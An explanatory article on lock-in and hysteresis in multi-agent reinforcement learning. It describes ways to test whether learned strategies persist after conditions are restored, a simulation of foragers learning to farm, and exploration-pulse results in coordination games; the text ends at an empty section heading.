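# Lock-in in reinforcement learning agents: when a learned strategy is not given up after conditions change back

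## What lock-in means for learning agents and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Groups of these agents sometimes adopt a new strategy when their circumstances change, then keep it when the old circumstances return. This persistence is called lock-in, a term from economics. Many of the methods for testing it come from ecology, which studies similar effects. For example, pollution can turn a lake murky, and the lake may stay murky after the pollution stops.

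### How an agent learns

A learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It uses the reward to adjust its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The policy may be a table of values or a neural network, and it often starts out random (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*).

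The agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of rewards over time, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003 per cent of its full value at γ = 0.9, but about 90 per cent at γ = 0.999. A strategy that takes a hundred steps of effort before it produces a reward is therefore learnable in practice only at the higher γ.

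Designers make agents explore because an agent that always took the action that looked best would never find out whether another was better. One common method is to set a temperature. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and at high temperatures it chooses almost at random. Another method is to add a bonus for randomness to the learning objective. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses how this kind of exploration affects how much outcomes depend on learning history. The two are connected because an agent that has stopped trying its old strategy gets no evidence that the strategy works well again.

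The learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the policy, matters for a similar reason. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a common rule that shrinks this rate over time so that learning can converge. Late in training under such a rule, an agent may keep its strategy through almost any change simply because it has nearly stopped learning.

Most learning algorithms assume that taking the same action in the same state always gives the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails when other agents in the environment are also learning. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to a player who always plays rock. If that player switches to another move, paper is no longer the best reply, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this the moving-target problem.

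Other learners can also cause an agent's lock-in. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a game in which the best combination of actions gives a reward of 11 and a lone departure from it brings a penalty of 30. Mismatches are frequent while all the agents are still exploring, so the best action looks risky and the group settles on a safe one with a lower reward.

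### A road with two thresholds

To show how a group gets stuck, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and no law sets which side of the road to drive on. Drivers have no preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more people use it. A chance event, perhaps a dog running into the road, gives one side a lead, and everyone else starts using that side.

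Simple arithmetic extends the island example to the other terms. Let x be the share of drivers on the left. Driving on the right is worth 1 − x, and driving on the left is worth x + b, where b is a bonus the government pays for using the left. Driving on the left is better when x is greater than (1 − b)/2.

With no bonus, everyone ends up on the left if more than half start there, and on the right if fewer than half do. Each of these ranges of starting shares is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to a given regime. The island is *bistable*, because either regime can persist under the same conditions, and *path-dependent*, because early chance events determine which regime develops.

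Now suppose that everyone drives on the right and the government slowly raises the bonus. No one switches until b passes 1, when even a lone driver gains by moving left. Then everyone moves. When the government withdraws the bonus and b returns to 0, everyone stays on the left. They go back only when b falls below −1, that is, when the fine for driving on the left exceeds 1. The *switching threshold* is +1, the *return threshold* is −1, and the gap between them is *hysteresis*. Driving on the left is *locked in* at b = 0, meaning that it sustains itself, so restoring the earlier conditions does not restore the earlier behaviour.

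Plotting the share of left-hand drivers against the bonus b gives a folded curve. The lower line, where nobody drives on the left, covers all values of b up to 1. The upper line, where everybody does, covers all values from −1 upward. The two lines overlap between −1 and 1, and a slanting line between them marks the border of the basins.

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, use a smoother version of the same curve. In one of their examples, Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, underwater plant cover followed one path as phosphorus rose and a different one as it fell. They caution that self-reinforcement produces two regimes only if it is strong enough, so finding a feedback loop does not show that the curve folds. For example, if the islanders had strong and varied tastes about which side to use, their numbers might shift smoothly with the bonus. The same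 caution applies to learning agents.

### Where the word comes from

The term "lock-in" became common through a later paper, Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Puffert's encyclopedia article *path dependence* explains the model with numbers. Half the adopters prefer technology A, which is initially worth 10 to them, while technology B is worth 8. The other half have the opposite preference. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for later adopters. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, its added value outweighs the difference in taste, and everybody chooses A from then on. Because the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, the lead fluctuates until it passes that threshold, after which it can only grow.

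The worse technology can win. In a variant of the model, A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been worth 31.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people with foresight would not let this happen, because the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Defenders of the idea replied, in Puffert's account, that people lack this foresight when a technology is new. Reinforcement learners are usually even less able to avoid lock-in, because an agent that learns only from its own trials has little basis for valuing a strategy it has never tried, and independent learners cannot agree on a joint move unless a designer gives them a way to do so.

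In another respect, learners are freer than Arthur's adopters, who choose only once. Learners can revise their behaviour thousands of times, so a regime lasts among them only if something keeps renewing it.

### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim about lock-in is that the outcome depends on history. An experimenter can test this by starting several runs differently under the same conditions and checking whether their outcomes differ. *Learning to Choose* (2026), which concerns a system that learns which problem-solving method to use, proposes such a test. The test forces different first choices and computes a path-dependence score from the variance of the best rewards. This score would not distinguish between two runs that settle on different strategies with equal rewards.

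Such runs also have to be long. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 ecological experiments and judged 14 of them inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen of the others demonstrated alternative states and eight demonstrated their absence. Ten of the twelve conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative states, but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments did, which is a reason to be careful about applying findings from a simulation outside it.

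A stronger claim is that the regime persists after the earlier conditions return. Comparing different starting points can show that two regimes are possible, but not whether a change in conditions would ever move the agents from one to the other. Testing the stronger claim therefore requires changing the conditions and then restoring them, with the agents learning throughout.

The strongest claim is that agents can never leave the regime. No finite run can show this, so it requires an argument that no reachable condition, disturbance or amount of exploration leads back, perhaps because something the old behaviour needed is permanently gone. Experiments can support "effectively irreversible", meaning that no return occurred within the range and time tested. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) use that phrase in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning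 agents* for simulated foragers that took up farming, although their simplified equations contain a return threshold.

### Trapped, or better off

Economists tend to use "lock-in" as a criticism. An article on the legal site FindLaw describes it as attachment to something inferior when better alternatives exist, people know of them and switching would not cost much. Persistence alone does not show that a strategy is inferior. Agents may keep a new strategy because it is better than the old one they were stuck in, and the temporary change may only have pushed them into finding it.

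Comparing rewards under the restored conditions distinguishes these cases. If the whole group would earn less by going back, the agents are not trapped. If the group would earn more but any single agent that went back alone would lose, the agents face a coordination problem like the game with the penalty of 30. If an agent would gain by going back alone but still does not, the cause is the learning itself, for instance too little exploration or a learning rate that has shrunk almost to zero.

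### Where memory of the past can sit

If conditions are the same as before and behaviour is not, something else in the system must differ. There are four places to look.

- **The network's weights.** Learning continues from wherever earlier training left the policy, and from there the old strategy may be hard to reach.
- **The other agents' policies.** Each agent may be responding well to what the others now do, as every driver on the island is.
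- **The physical environment.** Agents may have cleared ground, spread seeds or used up a stock. This can carry the past only if it survives between training episodes, and many simulations, including that of Hamon and colleagues, reset the world each time.
- **The data or context.** An agent may train on stored experience from the earlier period, and a language model may respond to a transcript that still contains it.

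More than one of these can apply at once. New agents in a changed landscape may learn the behaviour that suits it, and old agents may change a restored landscape again.

### The reversal test

A reversal test traces the folded curve directly.

1. Hold the condition at its starting value and train the agents until their behaviour settles.
2. Move the condition a small step, let the agents settle again, and record what they do. Repeat until the new regime takes over. That value is the switching threshold.
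3. Bring the condition back by the same steps, with exploration and the learning rate at the same levels as on the way out.
4. If the old regime has not returned at the starting value, continue past it in search of the return threshold.
5. Repeat the whole sweep more slowly.

If behaviour follows the same path when conditions change and when they change back, it depends on present conditions and there is no lock-in. If the two paths differ but the gap closes when conditions change more slowly, the agents were only slow to adapt. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that some gap will always appear unless the system responds much faster than the condition changes.

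The size of the loop does not show whether an agent is locked in either. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave a language-model agent a simulated mood and measured the area between its fall and its recovery. The area was zero when nothing carried over between turns, 4.36 with simple carry-over and 21.19 with strong momentum. A loop requires some memory, but simple carry-over only delays the response, and the delay fades once the input stops changing.

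A gap that remains under slower sweeps is hysteresis. If the return threshold lies beyond the starting value, the regime is locked in at the original conditions, and the test also measures how far conditions must move to undo it. If no return appears, the regime is effectively irreversible over the range tested. The condition varied can also be a property of the learner. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), raising one learner's temperature and then setting it back leaves the system at a different equilibrium.

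How long to wait at each step is a matter of judgement. Schröder and colleagues required a state to last until all its original inhabitants had been replaced. For learning agents, a reasonable minimum is the time an untrained group needs to learn the old behaviour. Even that may be too short. The Dutch lake Zwemlust stayed clear for six years after managers intervened, then began to return to its earlier state.

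### The fresh-learner test

A reversal test can show that a regime persists without showing what maintains it. The fresh-learner test replaces parts of the system one at a time to find the cause.

1. With the earlier conditions restored, save a copy of the whole system: networks, environment and stored data.
2. Train an entirely new group in a newly reset environment, with no inherited data.
3. Return to the saved copy, replace one agent with an untrained one, and train it among the others.
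4. Replace all the agents but keep the environment and data. Then do the reverse, keeping the agents and resetting the rest.

The all-new group is the control. If it learns the old behaviour while the experienced agents keep the new one, the difference comes from the agents' history. If it learns the new behaviour, present conditions may be enough to produce that behaviour, and the first group's original strategy may have resulted from chance or too little training.

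If the control does learn the old behaviour, and the lone newcomer also adopts the old strategy and gets more reward than its companions, then the companions' own networks are keeping them on the new strategy. If the newcomer learns the new strategy instead, its surroundings are enough to produce it. Replacing all the agents then separates the influence of the other agents from that of the environment and data. If an entirely new group still adopts the new strategy in the inherited environment and with the inherited data, the old agents' policies were not needed to sustain it.

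Untrained agents usually explore more and learn faster than experienced ones, so a newcomer may adopt the original strategy for that reason alone. To check this, experimenters can do another run in which the experienced agents keep their weights but use the newcomer's exploration and learning rates. If the experienced agents then return to the original strategy, their weights were not preventing it, and they needed only more exploration or faster learning.

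## Simulated foragers that learn to farm

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues built a small simulated world in which agents can live by gathering wild plants or by growing a crop. The agents get a reward only for harvesting food, and have to learn by trial and error that sowing, weeding and watering lead to more of it. Hamon's doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes an earlier version of the simulation and gives preliminary results.

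### The world and the agents

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a water source in the middle. Summers and winters alternate, each lasting 20 time steps. Three plants grow there:

- **The crop** gives a reward at harvest and spreads by seed, but competes poorly.
- **The weed** also spreads by seed. It gives no reward and crowds out the crop.
- **The wild plant** gives a fixed reward of 1. It appears at random in summer and needs no care.

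In the last ten steps of summer, crops and weeds drop seeds on nearby cells. Then all the plants die, and only seeds survive the winter. When summer returns, a cell is more likely to sprout a crop if it holds many crop seeds, and less likely if it also holds weed seeds. The weed has a small advantage that adds up over the years. With no agents present, the crop in Hamon's version almost disappears.

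The main experiments use four agents that can walk, harvest, and pick up or drop water and seeds. In Hamon's version, each agent sees the 11 by 11 cells around it and can also spend a step protecting the crops next to it from the other agents.

Each agent has its own policy, a transformer network that chooses actions based on recent observations, actions and rewards. The agents train separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. A bonus for randomness keeps the agents exploring.

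A run lasts a million episodes, each with 1,024 steps, or about 25 summers and winters. Each episode begins with a fresh grid, with seeds and agents in random places. The agents therefore have to create their field again every time, and farming persists from one episode to the next only through their policies.

The agents learn to farm without instruction, but the designers made this easier. Hamon let agents move and harvest in the same step because weeding would otherwise take so long that they would struggle to connect it with the later reward.

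### How the agents' work changes what pays

At first the crop is a poor choice. The researchers set its reward, before a small harvesting cost, by the formula

R = (1 + w) / (1 + e^(−ξ(g − 1))),

where g is the plant's growth from 0 to 1, w is the number of steps for which its cell has been wet that season, and ξ (xi) sets how sharply the value rises as the plant matures. A fully grown plant has g = 1, so the formula reduces to (1 + w)/2. A dry crop plant is worth 0.5, half as much as a wild plant. One that has stood in wet soil for ten steps is worth 5.5.

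Watering also helps the crop spread, because a watered plant counts double when the program works out how many seeds fall nearby. If an agent removes a weed before the end of summer, the weed drops no seeds, so more crops sprout the next year. When more crops grow around the water source, each trip with water raises the value of more food, and agents walk less to find food.

These effects reinforce one another, but an untrained agent experiences few of them. If it drops one seed, the seed may not sprout, a weed may take the cell, or another agent may eat the plant. Farming yields a high reward only when several kinds of work are combined.

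### From foraging to farming

Untrained agents have almost no effect on the landscape. The crop rises and falls with the seasons much as it would without them.

Hamon followed one run in which this changed. Early in training, the agents moved around a lot and ate mostly wild plants. They began dropping water very early, perhaps because watering raises the value of a crop plant even when nobody has weeded or sown. In the transition that followed, the agents gathered closer together and protected crops more often. The number of crop plants rose steadily, and the agents moved less and ate fewer wild plants. Later they spread out slightly and protected crops less often, possibly because they had learned to tend a larger area.

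By the end they kept a field next to the water, clearly separated from the weeds. Hamon suggests the field was there because water is close by and weeds cannot invade from the water's side.

Trained agents in the 2026 version also work by season, removing weeds in summer and spreading water and crop seeds in winter. This schedule suits the rules of the world, because weeds are present only in summer and seeds sown in winter are in place when sprouting begins. Winter work also takes no time away from harvesting, since there is nothing to harvest then.

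In one of Hamon's runs, a single agent carried all the water and another did most of the sowing, but in most of the runs that led to farming, the agents shared nearly all the tasks.

### When agents discover farming

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues find that agents discover farming only if they give enough weight to later rewards and wild food is scarce. They compare a successful case with two failures, one with too low a discount factor and one with plentiful wild plants.

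The first failure occurs because a field takes so long to produce a reward. A year, made up of one summer and one winter, lasts 40 steps, and building up a field can take several years. The table shows how much of its value a reward keeps at each of the four discount factors that Hamon tested.

| Discount factor | Reward one year (40 steps) away | Reward five years (200 steps) away |
|---|---|---|
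| 0.85 | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 82% |

Farming emerged fully only when the discount factor was very high and wild plants were scarce. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 still gives weight to next summer's food, but it has little incentive to give up food now for a field that will be at its best in five years.

In the second failure, agents look far enough ahead but keep foraging. Hamon varied the chance that a wild plant appears in a given cell at each summer step from 0.0014 to 0.0448. Over a whole summer, about 3 per cent of cells produce a wild plant at the lowest setting and about 60 per cent at the highest. When food is that common, an agent misses an easy meal with every step it spends weeding or carrying water.

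According to Hamon, farming would have earned more even there, but foraging is a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a very different strategy would be better. So the agents that never discover farming are the ones stuck with the worse strategy. In the 2026 version, however, a new wild plant replaces any crop in its cell, so abundant wild food damages fields as well as making foraging easier. This may reduce the advantage of farming.

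Exploration also matters. In Hamon's tests, agents farmed when the bonus for randomness was high and wild plants were scarce. The boundary between foraging and farming was sharp, but its exact position is uncertain because each point on the map is an average of only three runs.

These results are for agents that start with no experience. Agents that had already learned to farm kept farming when the researchers made wild plants abundant again.

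### Free riders in larger groups

Any agent can eat from the field, including free riders that did none of the work. The researchers call these agents "cheaters".

An example with invented numbers shows why group size matters. Suppose an agent that weeds loses 1 unit of harvest but adds 5 units to the field's yield, which the group shares equally. In a group of four, the agent gets back 1.25 units, a net gain. In a group of five, it breaks even. In a group of ten, it gets back 0.5 units, so it does better by leaving the weeding to others, even though its weeding would give the group as a whole a net gain of 4 units.

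In the simulation, farming appeared only in groups of about five agents or fewer. The limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one episode to the next instead of starting at random ones. This may be because agents that start near their old neighbours and the water can return to work sooner, but this is a guess.

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues attribute the limit to free riders. This is plausible, but across group sizes they measured whether farming appeared, using the amount of crop and the highest levels of watering, weeding and foraging by any agent. Farming could also fail in large groups because it is harder to learn. More learners make the environment less predictable, and more agents can strip the young crop before any of them discovers the benefit of tending it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give each agent a private plot in an equally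 crowded world. If farming returned, free riding would be the likely cause of the limit.

With four agents, Hamon found no strong free riding, as every agent did some of the work. The ability to protect crops may have discouraged free riding, and Hamon proposes removing that ability to test this.

### Does copying stop free riders?

The researchers then let successful agents multiply. If an agent's total reward reaches an upper threshold, a new agent with a copy of its policy joins at the next episode. If the total falls to a lower threshold, the agent dies. The team capped the population at 32 to save computing time. In Hamon's version, each copy keeps learning independently of its parent.

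Under these rules, farming spread well beyond groups of five. The population grew over time where agents farmed but stayed at about 15 where they did not. The crop grew faster than linearly, even after the number of agents had stopped rising. Hamon's earlier runs show that farming groups could grow because newcomers added to the workforce, whereas extra foragers cannot make more wild plants grow. Each newcomer to a farming group briefly lowered the others' rewards, but these recovered once it began contributing.

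The researchers call this copying "social learning" and describe it as a "firewall" against free riders. But the rule does not exclude free riders, because it copies any agent with enough reward. A free rider in a good field should earn at least as much as the agents that tend it, and its copy will inherit its free riding.

Something else in the set-up must therefore favour farming, and there are several candidates. The rule gives no extra copies for earning far above the threshold, so a free rider that earns slightly more than a farmer gains no advantage once both qualify. Free riding also limits itself, because if the field declines, rewards fall, births stop and agents begin to die, which brings the group back towards a size at which farming is worthwhile.

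The order of events may matter most. A population that learns to farm while it is small can fill up with copies of agents that already know how, whereas a large group of untrained agents has to discover farming under much harder conditions. If so, copying helps because new agents don't have to discover farming themselves, and it may do little directly against free riders.

Comparing runs with and without copying cannot settle the question, because copying simultaneously changes the number of agents, their starting policies and which policies survive. A more direct test would stop all births and deaths once 32 farmers are present, then let the farmers keep learning. If farming lasted, the inherited policies would be enough to sustain it in a group where untrained agents fail. Experimenters could also add a few trained free riders to a farming population with copying switched on. If copying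 protects farming from free riders, their share of the population should shrink.

Population growth could make farming harder to give up. A world that supports about 15 foragers cannot feed 32, so many agents would die if the group returned to foraging. However, the farmers that ignored the return of wild plants were in a group of fixed size, so their persistence did not depend on population growth.

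### Earlier simulations of a shared resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential earlier simulation of restraint in using a resource. Independent learners collect apples, which regrow faster when other apples are nearby. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps.

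For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too unskilled to exhaust the apples. Then they became so efficient that they destroyed the supply, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500, because agents learned to use the beam against rivals. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to regrow.

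Continued learning led the group out of the collapse, so it was not a case of lock-in. The beam was important to the recovery. When the researchers disabled it, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam, and that agent learned to guard a territory and harvest there sustainably.

Perolat and colleagues deliberately left out work that increases the supply. Their agents can protect the apples only by taking fewer or keeping others away, whereas the farmers can grow more food. The farmers can therefore gain more, but free riders can also exploit their labour.

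Both simulations restore the landscape after every episode. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) removed these resets in a world where agents' networks change by evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Hamon's thesis compares two runs of this simulation. In one run, rich patches of food survived in the corners, and agents that stayed near a patch and ate sparingly lived alongside agents that travelled and ate whatever they found. In the other, the population stripped the whole map, and travellers dominated. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate how the landscape in the farming simulation could preserve the effects of past behaviour if it were no longer reset.

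### What the model leaves out

The farmers can carry unlimited water and seeds, but they cannot store food. Stored food would let them survive a bad season and might make farming attractive to less patient agents, but free riders could also take it.

The simulated plants do not evolve between the first episode and the last, so farming cannot become more rewarding through domestication, and the crop cannot come to depend on the farmers. Human farmers changed their crops by selection, favouring higher yields and plants that keep their seeds until harvest.

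Copying is also the only form of social learning in the model. A newcomer receives a complete policy at birth, and agents cannot teach one another or combine one agent's method of watering with another's method of weeding. Human farming spread partly through such exchanges, which can carry a practice to people not descended from its inventors.

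## Learners stuck with the worse of two technologies

The farming world has too many interacting parts to solve on paper. But when learners have only two options and follow a simple rule, a few lines of algebra show which regimes can last, when each one disappears and whether it comes back.

In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020; journal version 2023) studied a large group in which everyone uses a wasteful technology, W, although a better one, S, is available. Each technology is worth more when more people use it. Their examples of W include cars that burn fuel, an old internet addressing system and the energy-intensive mining that secures Bitcoin.

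Let x be the share of the group that uses W. In one case of their model, a learner gets x − 0.2 from using W and 1 − x from using S, where 0.2 is the extra cost of running W. If everyone uses S, each learner gets 1. If everyone uses W, each gets 0.8, but a learner that switches to S while the others stay with W gets 0. The group faces the same problem as the island drivers, except that one of the two choices is better for everybody.

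### How the learners choose

The learners follow a rule called Boltzmann Q-learning. Each one keeps a number Q for each technology, which is its running estimate of the payoff. After every round it moves each estimate a small fraction δ (delta) of the way towards the latest payoff u:

new Q = old Q + δ(u − old Q).

It then chooses W with probability

x = e^(Q(W)/T) / (e^(Q(W)/T) + e^(Q(S)/T)),

where T is the temperature. If the estimates differ by 0.8, the learner picks the option that looks worse about once in 3,000 choices at T = 0.1, and almost a third of the time at T = 1. Because all the learners are alike, x is also the share of the group on W.

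Rearranging the formula gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q(W) − Q(S))/T. The gap between the estimates keeps moving towards the gap between the payoffs, so the share on W keeps changing too. For small steps, and with time measured in suitable units, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[u(W) − u(S) − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

The payoff difference u(W) − u(S) pulls the group towards whichever technology currently has the higher payoff. The logarithm is positive when more than half the group uses W and negative when less than half does, so the last term always pulls towards an even split. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls these two forces selection and diffusion, with the temperature setting their ratio.

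The group comes to rest where the forces balance, at what economists call a quantal response equilibrium. There, the learners' choices produce payoffs that lead them to make the same choices again. At T = 0, the stable resting points are Nash equilibria, where no learner can gain by switching alone.

### Three resting points or one

With the payoffs above, the expression in square brackets is 2x − 1.2 − T ln(x/(1 − x)). At T = 0 only the payoffs matter. W has the higher payoff when x is above 0.6 and S when x is below it, so a group that starts above 0.6 ends up entirely on W and one that starts below it ends up entirely on S. The point 0.6 is a resting point, but the smallest disturbance pushes the group away from it, so it is the border between the two basins of attraction.

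Solving the equation at higher temperatures gives the following shares.

| Temperature | Share on W in the W regime | Border between the basins | Share on W in the S regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 0.28 | 88% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | does not exist | does not exist | 2.1% |

The reason the W regime disappears can be seen on a graph. The payoff difference, 2x − 1.2, is a straight line, and the exploration term, T ln(x/(1 − x)), is a curve that is nearly flat in the middle and very steep at both ends. At low temperatures the line crosses the curve three times. As T rises, the curve gets steeper and the two upper crossings move closer together, until they meet at about T = 0.29 and x = 0.82 and then vanish. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation or a fold catastrophe.

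The line has a slope of 2, and the curve's slope is at least 4T. When T is 0.5 or higher, the curve is at least as steep as the line everywhere, so they can cross only once. Leonardos and colleagues prove more generally that for any running cost between 0 and 1 there is one critical temperature, always below 0.5. There are three resting points at temperatures below it and one at temperatures above it.

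### A temporary rise in temperature

If the whole group uses W and the temperature slowly rises, a few learners at first try S and do badly because hardly anyone else uses it. Even at T = 0.28, 88 per cent of the group still uses W, and if the temperature then falls, everyone returns to W.

Just above a temperature of 0.29, this regime no longer exists. Each learner that leaves W makes it less valuable for the rest, so the share on W falls from about 82 to about 2 per cent. When the temperature returns to 0, the last few learners also leave W, and the whole group uses S even though conditions are the same as at the start.

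Repeating the pulse does not bring W back. Starting from S, a rise to T = 0.3 puts only 2 per cent of the group on W, a rise to T = 0.5 puts 13 per cent there, and a rise to T = 1 puts 40 per cent there. The share never reaches half, and the border at T = 0 is at 60 per cent on W, so cooling always leads back to S.

In the reversal test's terms, the switching threshold is T = 0.29, and there is no return threshold at any temperature. A change in payoffs can still reverse the switch. At T = 0, a lone user of W gets −0.2 while everyone else gets 1, so a bonus of more than 1.2 for using W would bring the group back to W. Whether a regime is reversible can depend on which condition the experimenter varies. Similar loops appear in other models when the discount factor or the cost of vaccination is varied.

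Leonardos and colleagues prove that such a pulse works from any starting point in the W basin, for any running cost between 0 and 1. In their main illustration, the share on W drops from 69 per cent just before the critical point to 15 per cent just after it. Their equation gives these figures if W's running cost is about 0.04. The next table shows how the running cost affects the pulse, using three values that they also plot.

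| Extra cost of W | Critical temperature | Share on W just before | Share on W just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 65% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 98% | almost 0% |

The group must explore more to switch from the worse technology, W, to the better one, S, when the advantage of S is smaller. If W costs 0.8 more to run than S, a little exploration is enough.

Two further theorems concern how much the result depends on the exact model. One adds a disturbance to the payoff difference, which may vary with x and may work against the switch. The pulse still succeeds if the disturbance is always smaller than both the running cost and 1 minus that cost. In the worked example the limit is 0.2, since a larger disturbance could cancel the advantage of S. A planner who knows the payoffs only to within 0.1 would have to assume a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and so raise the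 temperature above 0.36 instead of 0.29. When Leonardos and colleagues simulated a disturbance that exceeded the limit, the result became ambiguous, because the group might stay mostly on W even at high temperatures.

The other theorem covers different rates at which a technology gains value as more people adopt it. The pulse works whenever total value grows faster than in proportion to the number of adopters. A temperature of 0.5 is always enough, if payoffs are measured in units of what each learner gets when everyone uses S. The straight-line payoffs of the worked example are among the hardest cases to shift.

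### Changing one learner out of two

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives an example with two learners that have different preferences. Each chooses between actions A and B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose A, the first learner gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4.

Both learners start out choosing mostly B. The first chooses A 5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and the second chooses it 14 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. The experimenter raises only the first learner's temperature, for instance to 5, until a single resting point remains, then lowers it back to 1. The first learner now chooses A 99.7 per cent of the time.

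On average, the pulse raises the pair's combined reward from about 7.4 to 8.7 per round but lowers the second learner's own reward from about 3.3 to 1.5. A participant who loses this much would have good reason to oppose the pulse.

The second learner's temperature also matters, even though it stays constant. In this game it has to be above about 1.44, because below that level the second learner sticks so firmly to its own preference that the same pulse leads the pair back to B.

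The paper proves that suitably ordered pulses can bring the players to the outcome with the highest total reward in nearly every game of this kind, provided the players match in that outcome. The exception is a game in which each player loses at least as much by deviating alone from the worse outcome as from the better one.

### When exploration leads to the worse outcome

That exception includes the Stag Hunt, a game with two hunters. If they hunt a stag together, they get 3 each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2 for a hare. If both hunt hares, they get 1.5 each. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting the stag, but 1.5 if both were hunting hares.

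Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated a stag hunt in which two learners began near the outcome where both hunt stags. That outcome disappeared as exploration rose. When exploration fell back to zero, the learners were hunting hares, and their reward stayed permanently at half its original level.

The Stag Hunt and the technology example have the same learning equation. If a share x of a large group hunts stags, stag hunting pays 3x and hare hunting pays 2x + 1.5(1 − x). The difference is 2.5x − 1.5, which is 1.25 times the 2x − 1.2 of the technology example. The hunters therefore follow the same path at temperatures 1.25 times as high, and the stag regime vanishes at about T = 0.36, when 82 per cent of the group still hunts stags, the same share as for the technology users. The switch raises the technology users' payoff from 0.8 to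 1 but lowers the hunters' from 3 to 1.5.

This happens because the learning rule responds only to the difference between the two options at the current value of x, not to how well off everyone would be after a switch. In games like these, a strong enough pulse leads to the *risk-dominant* outcome, the one whose action pays more on average against someone equally likely to choose either action. In the technology example, S pays 0.5 against an evenly split group and W pays 0.3. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare pays 1.75 and hunting stag pays 1.5.

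Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues chose payoffs for which S is always both better and risk-dominant, so their theorem covers only cases in which the safer choice is also the better one. Anyone who applies the method elsewhere first has to check that this holds. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can multiply or divide the final reward by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

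They also find that when the same outcome is safer for both learners, enough exploration by either one moves both to it. If their interests conflict, the result depends on when and how strongly each explores. In Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, the same exploration schedule for one learner led to different outcomes depending on the other's schedule.

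In a larger test, Leonardos and Piliouras used two learners that had ten actions each and shared a measure of success. They started runs near each of the 100 possible pairs of actions. The runs settled on many different outcomes before the pulse, but all of them reached the best outcome after it.

### How closely real Q-learning follows the equation

The derivation of the equation implicitly assumes that each learner updates its estimates for both technologies in every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the option it has just tried. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore states the result for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a modified version that makes larger updates for actions the learner seldom tries.

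Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show that the difference can change the behaviour itself. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Under some settings, ordinary Q-learners cooperate for so long that an observer would take cooperation to be their final strategy, but they eventually stop. The standard equation does not reproduce this long phase of cooperation.

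In the technology example, the assumption matters most when the temperature is low. At T = 0.1, a learner in the W regime tries S about once in 3,000 choices, so it would respond to an improvement in S much later than the equation predicts. A pulse of exploration would then also have the benefit of updating learners' old estimates.

The general picture seems to hold for the ordinary Q-learning algorithm. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), agents choose positions along a line to attract resources. With independent Q-learners, one stable arrangement split into several, as it did in the smooth equations, but the split came at systematically different values. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports that Q-learning in larger games converges to a single point when exploration is high enough and behaves in various ways below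 a critical rate. The existence of a critical temperature is therefore better supported than any particular value. The figure of 0.29 comes from the equation, and an experimenter would have to measure the critical temperature again for a real learner.

### Waiting for chance to end a regime

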